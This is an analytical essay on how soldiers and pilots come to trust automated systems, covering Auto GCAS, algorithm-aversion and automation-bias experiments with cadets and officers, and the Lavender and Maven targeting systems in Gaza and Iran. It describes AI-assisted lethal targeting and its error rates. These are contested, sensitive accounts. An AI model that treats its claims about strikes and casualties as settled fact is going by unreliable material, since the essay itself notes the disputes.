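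AFRL also states that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of these crashes, a figure that comes from comparing the design with past accidents. The count of saves can't confirm this figure, because it leaves out any crashes that the system failed to prevent. The count also doesn't show whether pilots now take more risks. Three of the 15 test pilots said that having Auto GCAS would change how they flew, and one admitted to flying lower more comfortably with it. Some also worried that pilots would use the chevrons to judge how close to the ground they could get. Like the drivers who had anti-lock brakes, pilots could lose some of the benefit by taking more risks. The best test would be to compare rates of crashes into terrain before and after Auto GCAS was introduced, for similar kinds of flying.

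The system's record in the F-16 helped it spread. It moved to the F-35 in 2019, seven years ahead of schedule according to Defense One's *Lifesaving Auto GCAS Software being integrated into first F-35s Seven Years Ahead* (2020), which is sponsored content. NAVAIR's *Test squadrons prove ATAWS ready for legacy Hornet pilots* (2025) recounts that the US Marine Corps wanted something similar for its older F/A-18 Hornets after seeing the system save F-16 pilots. The Hornet has manual throttles that the software cannot move, and the testers did not assume that what worked in an F-16 would work in a Hornet. They flew 64 test flights between 2023 and 2025, 16 of them specifically to look for unwanted warnings and recoveries.

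The Navy was slower. Congress called for safety improvements to the Navy's F/A-18s in the defence act for 2019, but the request went largely unanswered for years, according to Aviation Week. In October 2024 an EA-18G Growler, a closely related aircraft, hit terrain near Mount Rainier, killing both crew members. The Navy later stated in budget documents that Auto GCAS could have prevented several fatal F/A-18 accidents over two decades. In September 2026, Aviation Week reported that installation would begin. The Navy acted about a decade after the F-16's record became available, following further losses of its own and pressure from Congress.

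The software still does the same job, now in more types of aircraft. The Air Force developed a separate system for avoiding collisions in the air.

### People who abandoned a better algorithm

F-16 pilots trusted an imperfect machine more as they saw more of it. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports the opposite in experiments with students and online volunteers.

In the first experiment, 361 people played admissions officers and predicted how well real business students had done. A statistical model made predictions from the same data. Some participants first saw 15 of the model's predictions alongside the true results, some made 15 of their own and saw how they had done, some did both, and some did neither. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own predictions for ten more students or on the model's. The model's predictions would have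 earned them $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for their own. Yet people who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it than people who had not.

People who had seen only the model's results were also less confident in it, rating their confidence at 2.49 out of 5, compared with 3.04 for people with no experience of the model. Seeing their own mistakes did not significantly change people's confidence in themselves, although those mistakes were larger than the model's. Across all five experiments, 83% of the people who saw both sets of predictions saw the model do better, yet they were still among the least likely to bet on it.

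Dietvorst and colleagues had seen weaker results in some similar earlier studies, so they tested whether the finding would hold up. In one experiment, 410 people predicted how US states ranked for airline passengers, a task in which human errors were about twice as large as the model's. Among those who saw the model do better, the drop in willingness to choose it could have been chance (p = 0.111). The team repeated the experiment with 1,036 people and found a clear drop (p = 0.002). A fluke is therefore unlikely, though the replication was by the same team and used the same task. In chatbot experiments by Jones and colleagues, people with regular feedback followed a reliable chatbot much more often than an unreliable one. This does not contradict the earlier finding, because Jones and colleagues compared good machines with bad ones, whereas Dietvorst and colleagues compared people who had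 seen a good machine's errors with people who had not.

One likely reason the pilots reacted so differently is what they saw. The model's predictions missed by about 22 percentiles on average, so participants repeatedly saw it make mistakes, whereas Auto GCAS does nothing on most flights and its successes are dramatic. Another is that the participants could make the predictions themselves, while an unconscious pilot can't fly the aircraft. People were also more willing to choose the model over a stranger than over themselves, though this compares separate experiments. Pilots also had explanations for the errors and the prospect of a fix, which the participants lacked. Having some control may matter too. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2020) found that people will use an algorithm if they can adjust it even slightly.

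### What made the record persuasive

Four features of the Auto GCAS record probably explain most of the trust it earned, though nobody has tested them separately. An AI system that advises a commander on plans mostly lacks three of these features.

Pilots could see the outcome because the jet pulled up within seconds and the cockpit recording showed it. A commander who follows an AI's plan may wait days for a result, and that result will also depend on the weather, the enemy and how well the troops carried out the plan.

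It was also fairly clear what would have happened without the system, though there is some room for argument. Popular Science describes two cases in which unconscious pilots woke during the automatic pull-up and helped to recover the aircraft, but the Air Force Safety Center credited the system with both saves. It is much harder to know what would have happened under a rejected battle plan, because nobody can fight the same battle again, and often nobody can judge whether the advice was right.

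Auto GCAS has one narrow task, so each save is evidence of how it will perform in the next emergency of the same kind. An AI adviser may both summarise reports and recommend attacks, and even a hundred accurate summaries are little evidence that a recommended attack is a good idea.

Like Auto GCAS, a commander's AI adviser can have the remaining advantage of a trusted peer who vouches for it. But an F-16 pilot who vouched for Auto GCAS could point to a recording of an aircraft that would have crashed without it, while an officer who recommends planning software may only be able to say that its plans looked sensible. If colleagues trust the officer, the recommendation could spread confidence in the software through a headquarters before anyone knows whether its advice is good.

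## Experiments with cadets and officers: how they respond to AI advice

In an experiment, unlike with real battle plans, researchers can decide in advance when advice will be wrong and count how many people follow it. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues had 236 West Point cadets identify aircraft with help from an AI or a human analyst. The cadets followed wrong AI advice about half as often as civilians of a similar age. The result is encouraging, but one of the headline figures is probably misleading, and the civilians had taken the test three years earlier.

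### Ten aircraft and an adviser

The cadets were taking a compulsory course in international relations. Of the 529 invited, 236 completed the survey, typically in about 12 minutes. They had to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by comparing three features with a guide: wing taper, wing tip shape and tail shape. They practised on five aircraft with no time limit, and learned after each one whether they were right. They then judged ten more, each partly hidden, with 10 or 7 seconds for each. They could still see enough of the first five to work out the answer. The last five were harder, and sometimes one of the features was completely hidden.

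After most answers, a supposed team member offered advice, and the cadet could keep or change the answer. The adviser was either an AI or a human analyst. The survey described the adviser either as having "undergone extensive testing and training" for the task or as "still undergoing testing", and the advice was either right or wrong. The survey set these three factors at random, which made eight kinds of advice. In a ninth condition, the cadet got no advice and could not change the answer.

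The civilians came from an earlier survey. In 2022, Horowitz and Kahn gave the same task to about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia (*Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, 2023). Kahn and colleagues compared the cadets with the 702 respondents who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

### How often wrong advice changed people's answers

Kahn and colleagues measured automation bias only in the five easier rounds, where people could check the advice against the picture. Cadets changed a right answer to a wrong one on the AI's advice in 20 of 516 trials, or 3.9%. Civilians did so in 143 of 1,592, or 9.0%. The estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, attitudes to AI and background in AI.

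The modelled rates are about twice as high mainly because they leave out the trials in which the AI was right. The AI was wrong about half the time, so cadets received wrong advice in roughly 258 trials and civilians in roughly 796. Dividing 20 by 258 gives 7.8%, and dividing 143 by 796 gives 18.0%, so the adjustments changed little. For a commander who wants to know how often a cadet will follow wrong advice, the higher figure of about one time in twelve is the better answer.

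Even this figure includes people who were already wrong, so the advice could not have misled them. During practice, cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly and civilians 52%. If each group did as well in the easier rounds as in practice, wrong advice contradicted a right answer about 199 times for cadets and 414 times for civilians.

| Trials counted | Cadets who switched to a wrong answer | Civilians who switched to a wrong answer |
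|---|---|---|
| All easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Only those with wrong advice (modelled) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Only those where wrong advice contradicted a right answer (rough estimate) | 10% | 35% |

The last row is approximate, because the time limit and hidden features probably made first answers less accurate than practice answers. But it suggests that the usual figures understate how easily advice can mislead someone whose first answer is right, especially among the civilians.

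Some of the civilians' apparent automation bias may have been poor aircraft recognition. Guessing would give a practice score of about 50%, so the civilians' score suggests that many of them may have had little idea which aircraft was which. A person who is guessing has no strong reason to stick with the guess. A clear gap remains after the model adjusts for practice scores, which counts against this explanation. But a score out of five is a crude measure of skill, so the adjustment may have removed only part of the difference due to skill.

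The gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for the modelled rate is 4.4% to 12.1% for cadets and 15.0% to 21.3% for civilians. However, the cadets' result is based on only 20 mistakes, and the experiment tested only one kind of automation bias, because no cadet could miss an aircraft for lack of a warning.

### Why the figure for algorithm aversion is probably wrong

Kahn and colleagues also report algorithm aversion in 44.4% of the cadets' trials and 45.1% of the civilians'. They conclude that both groups rejected correct advice much more often than they accepted wrong advice. The conclusion is probably wrong, but if it were true, it would be worrying for an army that had bought a good system.

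The problem is again which trials they counted. The 236 cadets each did five easier trials, or 1,180 in total, and four of the nine conditions involved an AI. That gives about 524 trials with AI advice, close to the reported 516. The same calculation for the civilians gives 1,560, close to the reported 1,592. So the totals seem to cover every easier trial with an AI adviser, even those where the AI agreed with the person's first answer.

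The AI was right in about 258 of the cadets' trials. Kahn and colleagues count 229 of these, or 89%, as algorithm aversion. If all 229 were real rejections of the AI's advice, the cadets must have started with the wrong answer at least 89% of the time, although they had got 77% of the practice aircraft right. It is much more likely that in most of these trials the cadet already had the right answer and kept it when the AI gave the same one. Neither the paper nor its supplement explains how the researchers treated such cases, so this is an inference, but it's hard to see how else they could have reached 229.

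If the inference is correct, a cadet who identified every aircraft correctly and resisted all wrong advice would still show "algorithm aversion" in about half of all trials, as would one who ignored the adviser completely. The measure can't go much above 50%, and any group that seldom changes its answers will score slightly below 50%. The similar scores of cadets and civilians are therefore almost no evidence of whether the two groups distrust AI equally.

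A proper measure would include only the trials in which a person began with the wrong answer and got right advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the adviser from confidence in one's own answer. But the problem is bigger if many of the people they counted already agreed with the advice and so had nothing to reject. It remains unknown whether the cadets avoided wrong advice because they judged it well or just because they were reluctant to change their minds.

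### A label instead of a record

Cadets changed their answers more often when the adviser was described as extensively tested (8.5% of the time) than when it was described as still being tested (4.6%). They changed them about as often for an AI adviser (6.5%) as for a human one (6.1%). Among the civilians, neither the description of the testing nor whether the adviser was an AI or a human made much difference.

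Kahn and colleagues report in the text of their paper that cadets changed their answers 6.5% of the time overall and civilians 11.6%, but their summary tables give 14% and 23%, and they don't explain the difference. Cadets changed their answers less often than civilians in both sets of figures, but the exact size of the effect of testing is uncertain.

Kahn and colleagues interpret the cadets' response as a sign of "justified confidence", or well-calibrated trust. It is generally sensible to give more weight to a tested system, but in this experiment the advice was right about half the time whatever its label. Cadets who relied more on the supposedly tested adviser did not improve their accuracy by doing so.

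The cadets also had no way to discover this, because they got feedback only during practice, before any adviser appeared, and so never saw how often an adviser was right. The F-16 pilots who came to trust Auto GCAS had heard about its failures and watched it save someone, whereas the cadets were given only one sentence about testing. The experiment therefore shows how cadets respond to being told that a system is well tested, but not whether they would notice if it kept failing.

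### Did West Point make the difference?

Kahn and colleagues give three reasons for comparing cadets in 2025 with civilians in 2022. They argue that the aircraft task doesn't depend on knowledge of technology and that the average person's understanding of AI may not have changed much. They also consider the cadets' training the most important difference between the groups, and the age of the civilian survey doesn't affect that difference.

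The first reason holds for recognising aircraft, but the experiment measures how people react to an AI adviser. ChatGPT appeared at the end of 2022, and by 2025 students had much more experience of chatbots making mistakes. Kahn and colleagues themselves attribute some of the cadets' greater familiarity with AI to tools that arrived during those years. Civilian students might also have been harder to mislead in 2025 than in 2022.

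The groups differed in other ways too. The cadets were at an American academy and 72% of them were men, while the civilians came from nine countries and 43% were men. Cadets were more likely to be studying science or engineering. They were more enthusiastic about AI but more doubtful about its accuracy. Civilians who thought AI more accurate than humans outnumbered those who disagreed by 26.6 percentage points, while among cadets those who disagreed were ahead by 6.9 points.

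Any of these differences could have contributed to the result. Defense One (2026) reported that cadets "can be trained to be more appropriately skeptical" of AI, but the experiment included no training. It also didn't test the cadets before they entered West Point, so it can't show whether they did better because of what the academy taught them or because of the kind of people it admits. In the statistical model, neither background in AI nor attitudes to it predicted who would follow wrong advice, so the results don't support the idea that the cadets did better because they knew more about AI. A better test would compare new cadets with those about to graduate, and both with civilian students in the same year.

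The stakes were also low. Cadets got bonus points worth 0.1% of the course for completing the survey, whether or not their answers were right, and nobody's life depended on those answers. An officer who has to identify a real aircraft may be frightened and short of sleep. Real danger might make officers check the AI's advice more carefully, or it might make them more willing to accept whatever answer it gives. The experiment doesn't show which is more likely.

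### A little knowledge of AI

The full nine-country survey suggests that what people know about AI affects how much they rely on it, though reliance doesn't steadily rise or fall with knowledge. Horowitz and Kahn scored each person's background in AI by combining how much they had heard about it, their experience of using it or of programming, and their answers to two quiz questions. People with the lowest scores had a 20% chance of changing their answer after AI advice. The chance rose to 25% for people with a modest background and fell to 16% for those with the most.

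Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. On this account, complete beginners are wary of AI, people with some knowledge trust it too much, and people with a lot of knowledge come closer to trusting it the right amount.

The advice was right half the time, so changing an answer to follow it was not necessarily a mistake, and the curve alone doesn't show that people in the middle were biased. The results for people who had done poorly in practice offer some better evidence. When those with little background in AI changed their answers on its advice, they were right about 50% of the time, no better than chance. Those with more background were right nearly 70% of the time, and seem to have been better at telling which advice to take.

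However, only 25 of about 9,000 people were at the top of the curve, having answered both quiz questions correctly, compared with 33 of the 236 cadets. The survey also compared different people at one time and didn't follow anyone as they learned. If individuals move along the same curve, a short introductory course could make soldiers rely on AI more before they are better at spotting its mistakes. An army could check this by testing its soldiers before and after such a course.

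People's confidence in their own ability mattered too. Those who got every practice aircraft right changed their answers after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for those who got none right. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* reports a 2024 Australian experiment by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues in which people decided whether to shoot in simulated battlefield scenes. Software that labelled objects on the screen had no significant effect on their choices, perhaps for a similar reason, at least in simple scenes where they were confident about what they could see. AI advice may have its largest effect, good or bad, when people can't easily see the answer themselves, which is also when they are least able to check the advice.

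In the nine-country survey, describing the AI as extensively tested made people who already had a fairly positive view of AI noticeably more likely to take its advice, but it had less effect on people who distrusted AI in general. This suggests that a commander who shares test results with staff may mostly reassure those who already favour AI and persuade fewer of the sceptics.

### What senior officers want from an AI system

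Cadets will one day use these systems, but more senior officers help decide which ones the forces adopt. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports on an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, which prepare officers for senior command. Most were between 36 and 55, and future generals and admirals will come from this group.

Lushenko used a conjoint experiment, a kind of survey that presents people with descriptions whose features vary at random. The officers imagined a large war in which the US Army adopts a new AI technology against an equally strong enemy. They then read nine descriptions of such a technology and rated their trust in each from 1 to 5. Nine features varied:

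- whether it operated on the ground, in the air or in space
- its purpose, such as strikes, intelligence collection or protecting troops
- its precision
- how much control a human kept
- how many civilians died
- how many American soldiers it saved
- how much it contributed to the mission
- whether American rules, international rules or none governed it
- which other country had adopted it

Because the features varied independently, Lushenko could estimate the effect of each one. For precision, for example, he compared the average rating of systems with maximum precision to that of systems with moderate precision. The other features were mixed in the same way in both groups, so their effects largely cancelled out. The table gives the main differences on a scale from 0 (strong distrust) to 1 (strong trust).

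| Change in the description | Effect on trust |
|---|---|
| Highest number of civilian deaths instead of 0–2 | −0.31 |
| Maximum precision instead of moderate | +0.11 |
| Full autonomy instead of some human control | −0.09 |
| International rules instead of none | +0.09 |
| Intelligence collection instead of strikes | +0.07 |
| High contribution to the mission instead of medium | +0.05 |

Civilian deaths had by far the largest effect, about one and a quarter points on the original five-point scale. Precision had an effect of less than half a point. Trust fell once civilian deaths went above about 20, however much the system contributed to the mission. Several officers said they had weighed civilian deaths against the number of soldiers saved.

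The officers trusted systems that shared control with a human more than fully autonomous ones (0.68 compared with 0.59) and more than manually operated ones. Full autonomy worried them most in strikes. One officer wanted accuracy above 95% for "strike systems without a human to hold accountable". Another wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is." Even so, average trust in fully autonomous systems was above the middle of the scale.

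Lushenko emphasises the value of international oversight, but the officers trusted systems under American rules almost as much (0.66 compared with 0.67). Having rules at all seems to have mattered more than whose rules they were. Knowing that China or Russia had adopted the technology made no clear difference, so the survey gives little support to the idea that officers will trust AI more because rivals have it.

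The officers' answers were fairly consistent. When Lushenko showed them the same description at the beginning and end of the survey, their ratings matched 87% of the time. But the survey told them how many people had died and how much the technology had helped, which a commander doesn't know when deciding whether to rely on a system. Some of the large effect of civilian deaths must therefore be disapproval of a bad outcome rather than unwillingness to rely on a system before its results are known.

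Lushenko presents the results as evidence about AI in high-level decisions, such as how to respond in a crisis. But the survey described AI technologies used for tasks such as strikes and relaying communications, and no officer received a recommendation about strategy. In Brookings' *Trust but verify*, he describes the same survey as measuring willingness to work with AI "on the battlefield", which seems closer to what the officers saw. He argues that officers probably use similar criteria at every level of war. That may be true of precision or human control, but it's harder to say what "maximum precision" would mean for advice on whether to escalate a war.

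He also argues that the results contradict claims that military people defer to machines without thinking. The results do show that officers have views about which systems deserve trust. But the officers were rating their trust, and people who rate a system poorly may still follow it, as the students in the chatbot experiments did. Researchers would have to give senior officers bad advice to find out whether they accept it.

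### Approving strikes on an AI's recommendation

An Israeli study, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), came closer to doing that. Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a detailed replica of an AI system used in military targeting. They tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reprinted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky explains in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers rather than the AI. The difference was greatest when the strike would cause heavy collateral damage, meaning harm to civilians and their property.

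The West Point cadets treated human and AI advisers almost alike, which seems to conflict with the Israeli result. The tasks may explain the difference. The cadets identified aircraft in a survey, and a mistake harmed nobody, even in the imagined scenario. The Israelis had to imagine approving an attack that could kill civilians, and they may have wanted a person to share the responsibility, like the American officer who asked for someone to hold accountable.

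Shereshevsky and his co-authors call their finding algorithm aversion, but strictly, preferring a human source is algorithm aversion only if the AI's information was at least as good. A soldier who hesitates to approve a strike based on AI information when many civilians might die could be making a mistake or showing good judgement, depending on whether the AI identified the target correctly.

The researchers also found no evidence of automation bias. This is evidence against the assumption that soldiers will approve whatever an AI recommends, although Shereshevsky cautions that it is a single study with clear limitations. A group can be more sceptical of AI than of human analysts on average and still contain many people who accept wrong AI recommendations.

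When participants received more detailed information, the gap between human and AI sources disappeared. The researchers conclude that explanations reduce aversion and encourage people to think more carefully about the AI's recommendations. That may be right, but detail can also make a recommendation more convincing without helping people judge it. To distinguish these effects, researchers need to include some wrong recommendations with equally detailed support and test whether soldiers reject those and approve the sound ones.

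## Lavender in Gaza: an accuracy check that widened a system's role

In October 2023, Israeli intelligence officers were approving strikes with the help of Lavender, a system that estimated how likely each person in Gaza was to be a militant. Officers who spoke to journalists said the army first used Lavender only as an aid, then let them adopt its lists wholesale after a check of several hundred names found about 90% correct. The Israeli military denies much of this. If the officers are right, the army relied on a single accuracy check to give Lavender a far larger role in deciding whom to kill.

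### What the officers described

The war began after a Hamas-led attack on Israel killed around 1,200 people on 7 October 2023. Gaza's health authorities say Israel's campaign has since killed more than 73,000 Palestinians (Balmer, 2026, *Israeli whistleblowers detail Gaza civilian toll in Venice film*).

The main public account of Lavender is +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), for which the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham interviewed six unnamed intelligence officers. They said that in earlier wars the army had bombed people at home only if they were senior commanders, and only after an officer had gathered evidence on each one. After Hamas's attack in October 2023, they said, the army decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as a target, which meant tens of thousands of people, too many for officers to research one at a time.

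Lavender learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, another armed group. It then looked for those characteristics in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million people, and gave almost everyone a score from 1 to 100. The Washington Post, in its own investigation in December 2024, listed some factors that raised a score, such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, often changing address or phone number, or appearing in Hamas files. Officers set a threshold, and anyone who scored above it became a potential target.

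About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had marked. They judged that it had correctly identified affiliation with Hamas in 90% of cases, and the army approved its sweeping use. Officers told +972 Magazine that from then on they were to treat its output much like an order and did not have to look at the underlying intelligence. One senior officer, B., said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, checking only that it was a man, since the armed groups had no women. Other software, including a program called Where's Daddy?, alerted officers when a marked man entered his family's home. Two of the officers who spoke to the magazine said the army allowed a strike on a junior militant to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians.

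B. said the list reached 37,000 names at its peak, but that isn't the number of people the army attacked. The officers' accounts differ on how long the attacks lasted. One said the army bombed junior militants on a massive scale only in the first week or two, in which case it had nearly stopped by the time of the accuracy check. Another said that some weeks into the war, when ground troops entered Gaza, officers began tracking everyone Lavender had marked. It is therefore unclear how many strikes resulted from the check.

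### The denial, and what later reports support

The military gave its fullest reply in The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024). It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and said it used no AI system that identifies terrorists or tries to predict who is one. It also said that analysts must examine every target independently and that commanders assess the expected harm to civilians for each strike.

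The claim that Lavender predicts nothing is hard to believe. Three people familiar with the army's systems described the scores to The Washington Post. Before the war, the head of an army data science centre also gave a lecture about a tool that rated people by how similar they were to known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said, according to +972 Magazine, though he added that people made the final decisions.

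The rules may well require independent examination, as claimed, but officers did not always follow them. The Washington Post found that vetting took from three minutes to five hours for targets from Lavender or Gospel, a related system that marks buildings and other sites. Before the war, analysts needed two pieces of human-derived intelligence to confirm a Lavender prediction, and the army cut this to one when the war started. Some poorly trained soldiers attacked people without any confirmation, and at times the only requirement was that the target was male.

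Kahn and colleagues cite that investigation when they call the early reports of reviews lasting only seconds "likely incorrect". This goes too far. The investigation does suggest that many reviews took much longer than 20 seconds, but it also supports B.'s description of the male-only check. Both accounts could be accurate if practice varied between units and from week to week. Outsiders can't settle how common the shortest reviews were. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* points out that nobody can fully verify the claims unless the military gives access to its systems.

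The Guardian's *Israeli military creating ChatGPT-like tool using vast collection of Palestinian surveillance data* (2025) reported that the army's surveillance agency had built another AI tool from intercepted Palestinian communications. This shows the army's continued interest in AI, but not how accurate Lavender was.

In September 2026, Abraham and Rachel Szor released *NAZA*, a documentary named after the Hebrew military acronym for collateral damage. They write in +972 Magazine's *'NAZA'* (2026) that they interviewed 24 soldiers, most of them intelligence officers. Balmer reports that some of the soldiers said the phrase "daddy's home", picked up on a child's phone, was enough to trigger an airstrike. But the directors had already published some of the testimony in earlier investigations, so the 24 may include some of the original six witnesses.

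Zlochin (2026), in *NAZA documentary twists IDF safeguards for civilians into a blood libel*, doubts that the film's witnesses had first-hand knowledge of the decisions they describe. The Jerusalem Post's *Israel’s AI in Gaza, unpacking the claims of NAZA documentary* notes that in Abraham's own 2024 article, an officer said bombing remained "subject to an examination of collateral damage". This fairly corrects the idea that a Lavender score was enough to launch a strike. However, that examination concerned how many other people might die, and it gave officers no reason to find out whether Lavender had marked the right man.

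### From a sample to thousands of errors

The exact size of the sample is not public, only that it was "several hundred". Suppose the staff checked 300 names and judged 270 correct. The standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 300), or about 1.7 percentage points, and multiplying it by 1.96 gives a margin of 3.4 points on either side of 90%. Wilson's method, which works better for proportions close to 100%, shifts the range down slightly, giving a 95% interval of about 86% to 93%.

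If the list of 37,000 was as accurate as the sample, about 3,700 names on it were wrong, or roughly 2,600 to 5,100 based on the interval. A larger sample would have narrowed that range only slightly.

| Assumed sample | Judged correct | 95% interval for accuracy | Wrong names among 37,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 270 | 86% to 93% | 2,600 to 5,100 |
| 500 | 450 | 87% to 92% | 2,800 to 4,800 |
| 900 | 810 | 88% to 92% | 3,000 to 4,500 |

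These are people wrongly marked, not people killed. Someone who hears "90% accurate" may not picture thousands of wrong names. The army knew the rate when it approved the lists, and one officer told +972 Magazine that "mistakes were treated statistically".

Three hundred names are enough for a decent estimate if the staff drew them at random and judged them correctly. The interval accounts only for random sampling error. The bigger doubts are about how the staff judged the names and whether later lists resembled the one they sampled.

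### Why the true error rate could be higher

The checkers had to decide whether each person belonged to Hamas, presumably from intelligence files, some of which Lavender may also have used. B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes happened when a Hamas member had given his phone to a son, a brother or someone else. A checker who relied on the same phone records could easily make the same mistake. If 15% of the names were wrong and the checkers missed a third of the errors, they would have reported 90% accuracy.

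The 90% figure also depends on what the checkers counted as correct. +972 Magazine describes the check as a test of "affiliation with Hamas", but Hamas also ran Gaza's government. One source who had worked with the data science team said that the term "Hamas operative" was used loosely in the training data, which included civil defence workers. If the checkers used the term as loosely, they would have counted a civil defence worker as a correct identification. Some of the 90% may therefore not have met the military's own stated definition of a lawful target, which is a member of an organised armed group or someone who takes a direct part in hostilities.

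B. said that his superiors shouted at officers for more targets, and that on days without enough of them "we attacked at a lower threshold". Lowering the threshold adds people who look less like known militants, so the added names are probably wrong more often. Suppose, for illustration, that the check covered a list of 20,000 names that was 90% accurate, and that a lower threshold then added 17,000 names that were 70% accurate. The full list would contain 7,100 errors (2,000 + 5,100) and be 81% accurate. Officers could still have quoted the 90% figure, although it no longer described the list they were using.

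The war also changed the data. People fled their homes, lost their phones or handed them to relatives, and a check from the second week could not show how accurate Lavender would be after that. Like the imagined vehicle classifier in smoke, it could have become less accurate with no change to the software. The army could have detected this by checking a new sample every week or whenever it changed the threshold. It could also have learned from the strikes, but The New York Times' *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* (2024) found that the army routinely failed to review civilian harm afterwards.

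### What an error costs

An accuracy rate gives every wrong name the same weight and leaves out everyone else in the building. One officer gave the example of a Hamas member at home with ten civilians. Suppose the army bombed 1,000 such homes from a list that was 90% accurate. In 100 of them, the marked man would be a civilian at home with ten others, for a total of 1,100 civilians. The other 900 homes would contain 900 militants and 9,000 civilians. A perfect list would spare the 1,100, but most of the civilians in danger would be in the homes of men Lavender had identified correctly. How many civilians died would depend on the army's rules and on its estimates of who was inside.

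Those estimates could be crude. A soldier told The Washington Post that, for a campaign against about 50 buildings, analysts compared the number of phones connecting to a nearby cell tower with the number of people thought to live in the district. If the result suggested that a building was at most 25% occupied, the software showed a green light and a commander could decide whether to bomb. The method missed children without phones and anyone whose battery had run out. The directors of *NAZA* write in +972 Magazine that in many cases even a correctly identified target was not in the building.

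A careful human review could have caught some of the wrong names, but a check that the target was male could catch only the women, so every man Lavender marked by mistake would pass. One officer defended this on the grounds that in war there is no time to investigate every junior militant, but there is some reason to doubt that. The army's target centre had about 300 soldiers, according to The Washington Post. Spending half an hour on each of 37,000 names would have taken them 18,500 hours in total, or about eight eight-hour shifts each. They had other targets to vet, and some names would have needed more than half an hour. Still, a short review of every name seems to have been possible within weeks, and officers needed to review only the people they were about to attack.

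### Would human analysts have done better?

The best defence of Lavender is that its 90% accuracy should be compared with that of human analysts, who also make mistakes. B. trusted "a statistical mechanism" more than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago". If exhausted and grieving analysts would have been wrong about 20% of the time, Lavender would have halved the errors on a list of the same length. The military made a broader claim to The Washington Post, that its tools had reduced collateral damage and "raised the accuracy of the human-led process".

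Nobody has published the figures that would show whether this is true of Lavender. The same investigation mentions an internal audit that found language-processing software less accurate than a human officer would have been. The audit is only weak evidence against the defence, because it covered a different tool and the report gives no error rates.

The accuracy check can't show how accurate human analysts are either, because the people who did the checking also decided what counted as correct. *Lavender and Gospel* quotes a statement in which the military described its aim for Gospel as "a complete match" between the machine's recommendation and a person's identification. If staff judged Lavender the same way, the 90% measures how often it agreed with analysts, and the analysts themselves would score 100% however often they were wrong.

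A fair test would start with a random sample of people that includes some whom Lavender had not marked, since it may have missed militants. One group of analysts would judge them without seeing the scores, using the pre-war rule of two human-derived sources. Another group would see the scores and work under wartime pressure, and Lavender would make its own selection using its actual operating threshold. A separate team would then determine who was a militant from evidence that none of them had used, perhaps membership records captured later. The test would need nearly 700 judgements for each method to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 10% and 15%, and a sample of 300 would often miss that difference.

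Even a good result would not be enough to support the defence, which assumes that analysts would have produced a list of the same length. The army's former chief of staff said that analysts used to find 50 new targets a year in Gaza, and that Gospel produced 100 a day. No such comparison exists for Lavender, but the officers' account suggests a similar increase. If analysts had identified 1,000 junior militants with a 20% error rate, they would have made 200 errors. At half that rate, Lavender would have made 3,700 errors on its list of 37,000.

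Ben Daniel writes in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (2026) that "accuracy is not the same as restraint", and argues that greater precision became a reason to use more force. He regards the campaign as genocide and AI as the means that made killing on that scale possible. The arithmetic doesn't depend on accepting that view, but it also doesn't show that Lavender caused the policy. The officers said that the army first decided to attack junior militants, then turned to automation because the list was so long. Sir David Omand, a former head of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, made a similar point to The National (2024), saying that if things were going wrong, it was because people had "the wrong rules". People chose the threshold, the length of the review and the number of civilians a strike was allowed to kill. Without something like Lavender, though, officers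 would have struggled to apply those rules to tens of thousands of people, and the army might have had to leave most junior militants alone when they were at home with their families.

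## Maven in the Iran war: a disputed record at scale

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Their staffs used the Maven Smart System, software that gathers intelligence on one screen, marks possible targets and suggests how to attack them. That day, American forces hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab. Officials blamed people who had relied on old records, while critics say the pace of the campaign left too little time to check those records. Both could be true, but they lead to different views of how large a role Maven should have.

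### From a sensor reading to a strike order

Project Maven began in 2017, when American drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. The Maven Smart System grew out of it, with the data company Palantir as the main contractor. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from a Washington think tank, describes how the system works. It puts data from drones, satellites, radar, intercepted communications and documents on a single map. In 2024 the version at US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 sources. Image-recognition models pick out objects such as vehicles and mark each with a yellow box for an analyst to confirm or correct. When a user selects a target, the software ranks the weapons that could hit it by distance, fuel needed and time to strike. The user can then order the strike and watch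 its effect on the same screen.

Staff used to do this work with eight or nine separate systems. Drew Cukor, the founding director of Project Maven, said that people spent 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. Software that collects the data could give them more time to think, unless their headquarters uses the time saved to handle more targets.

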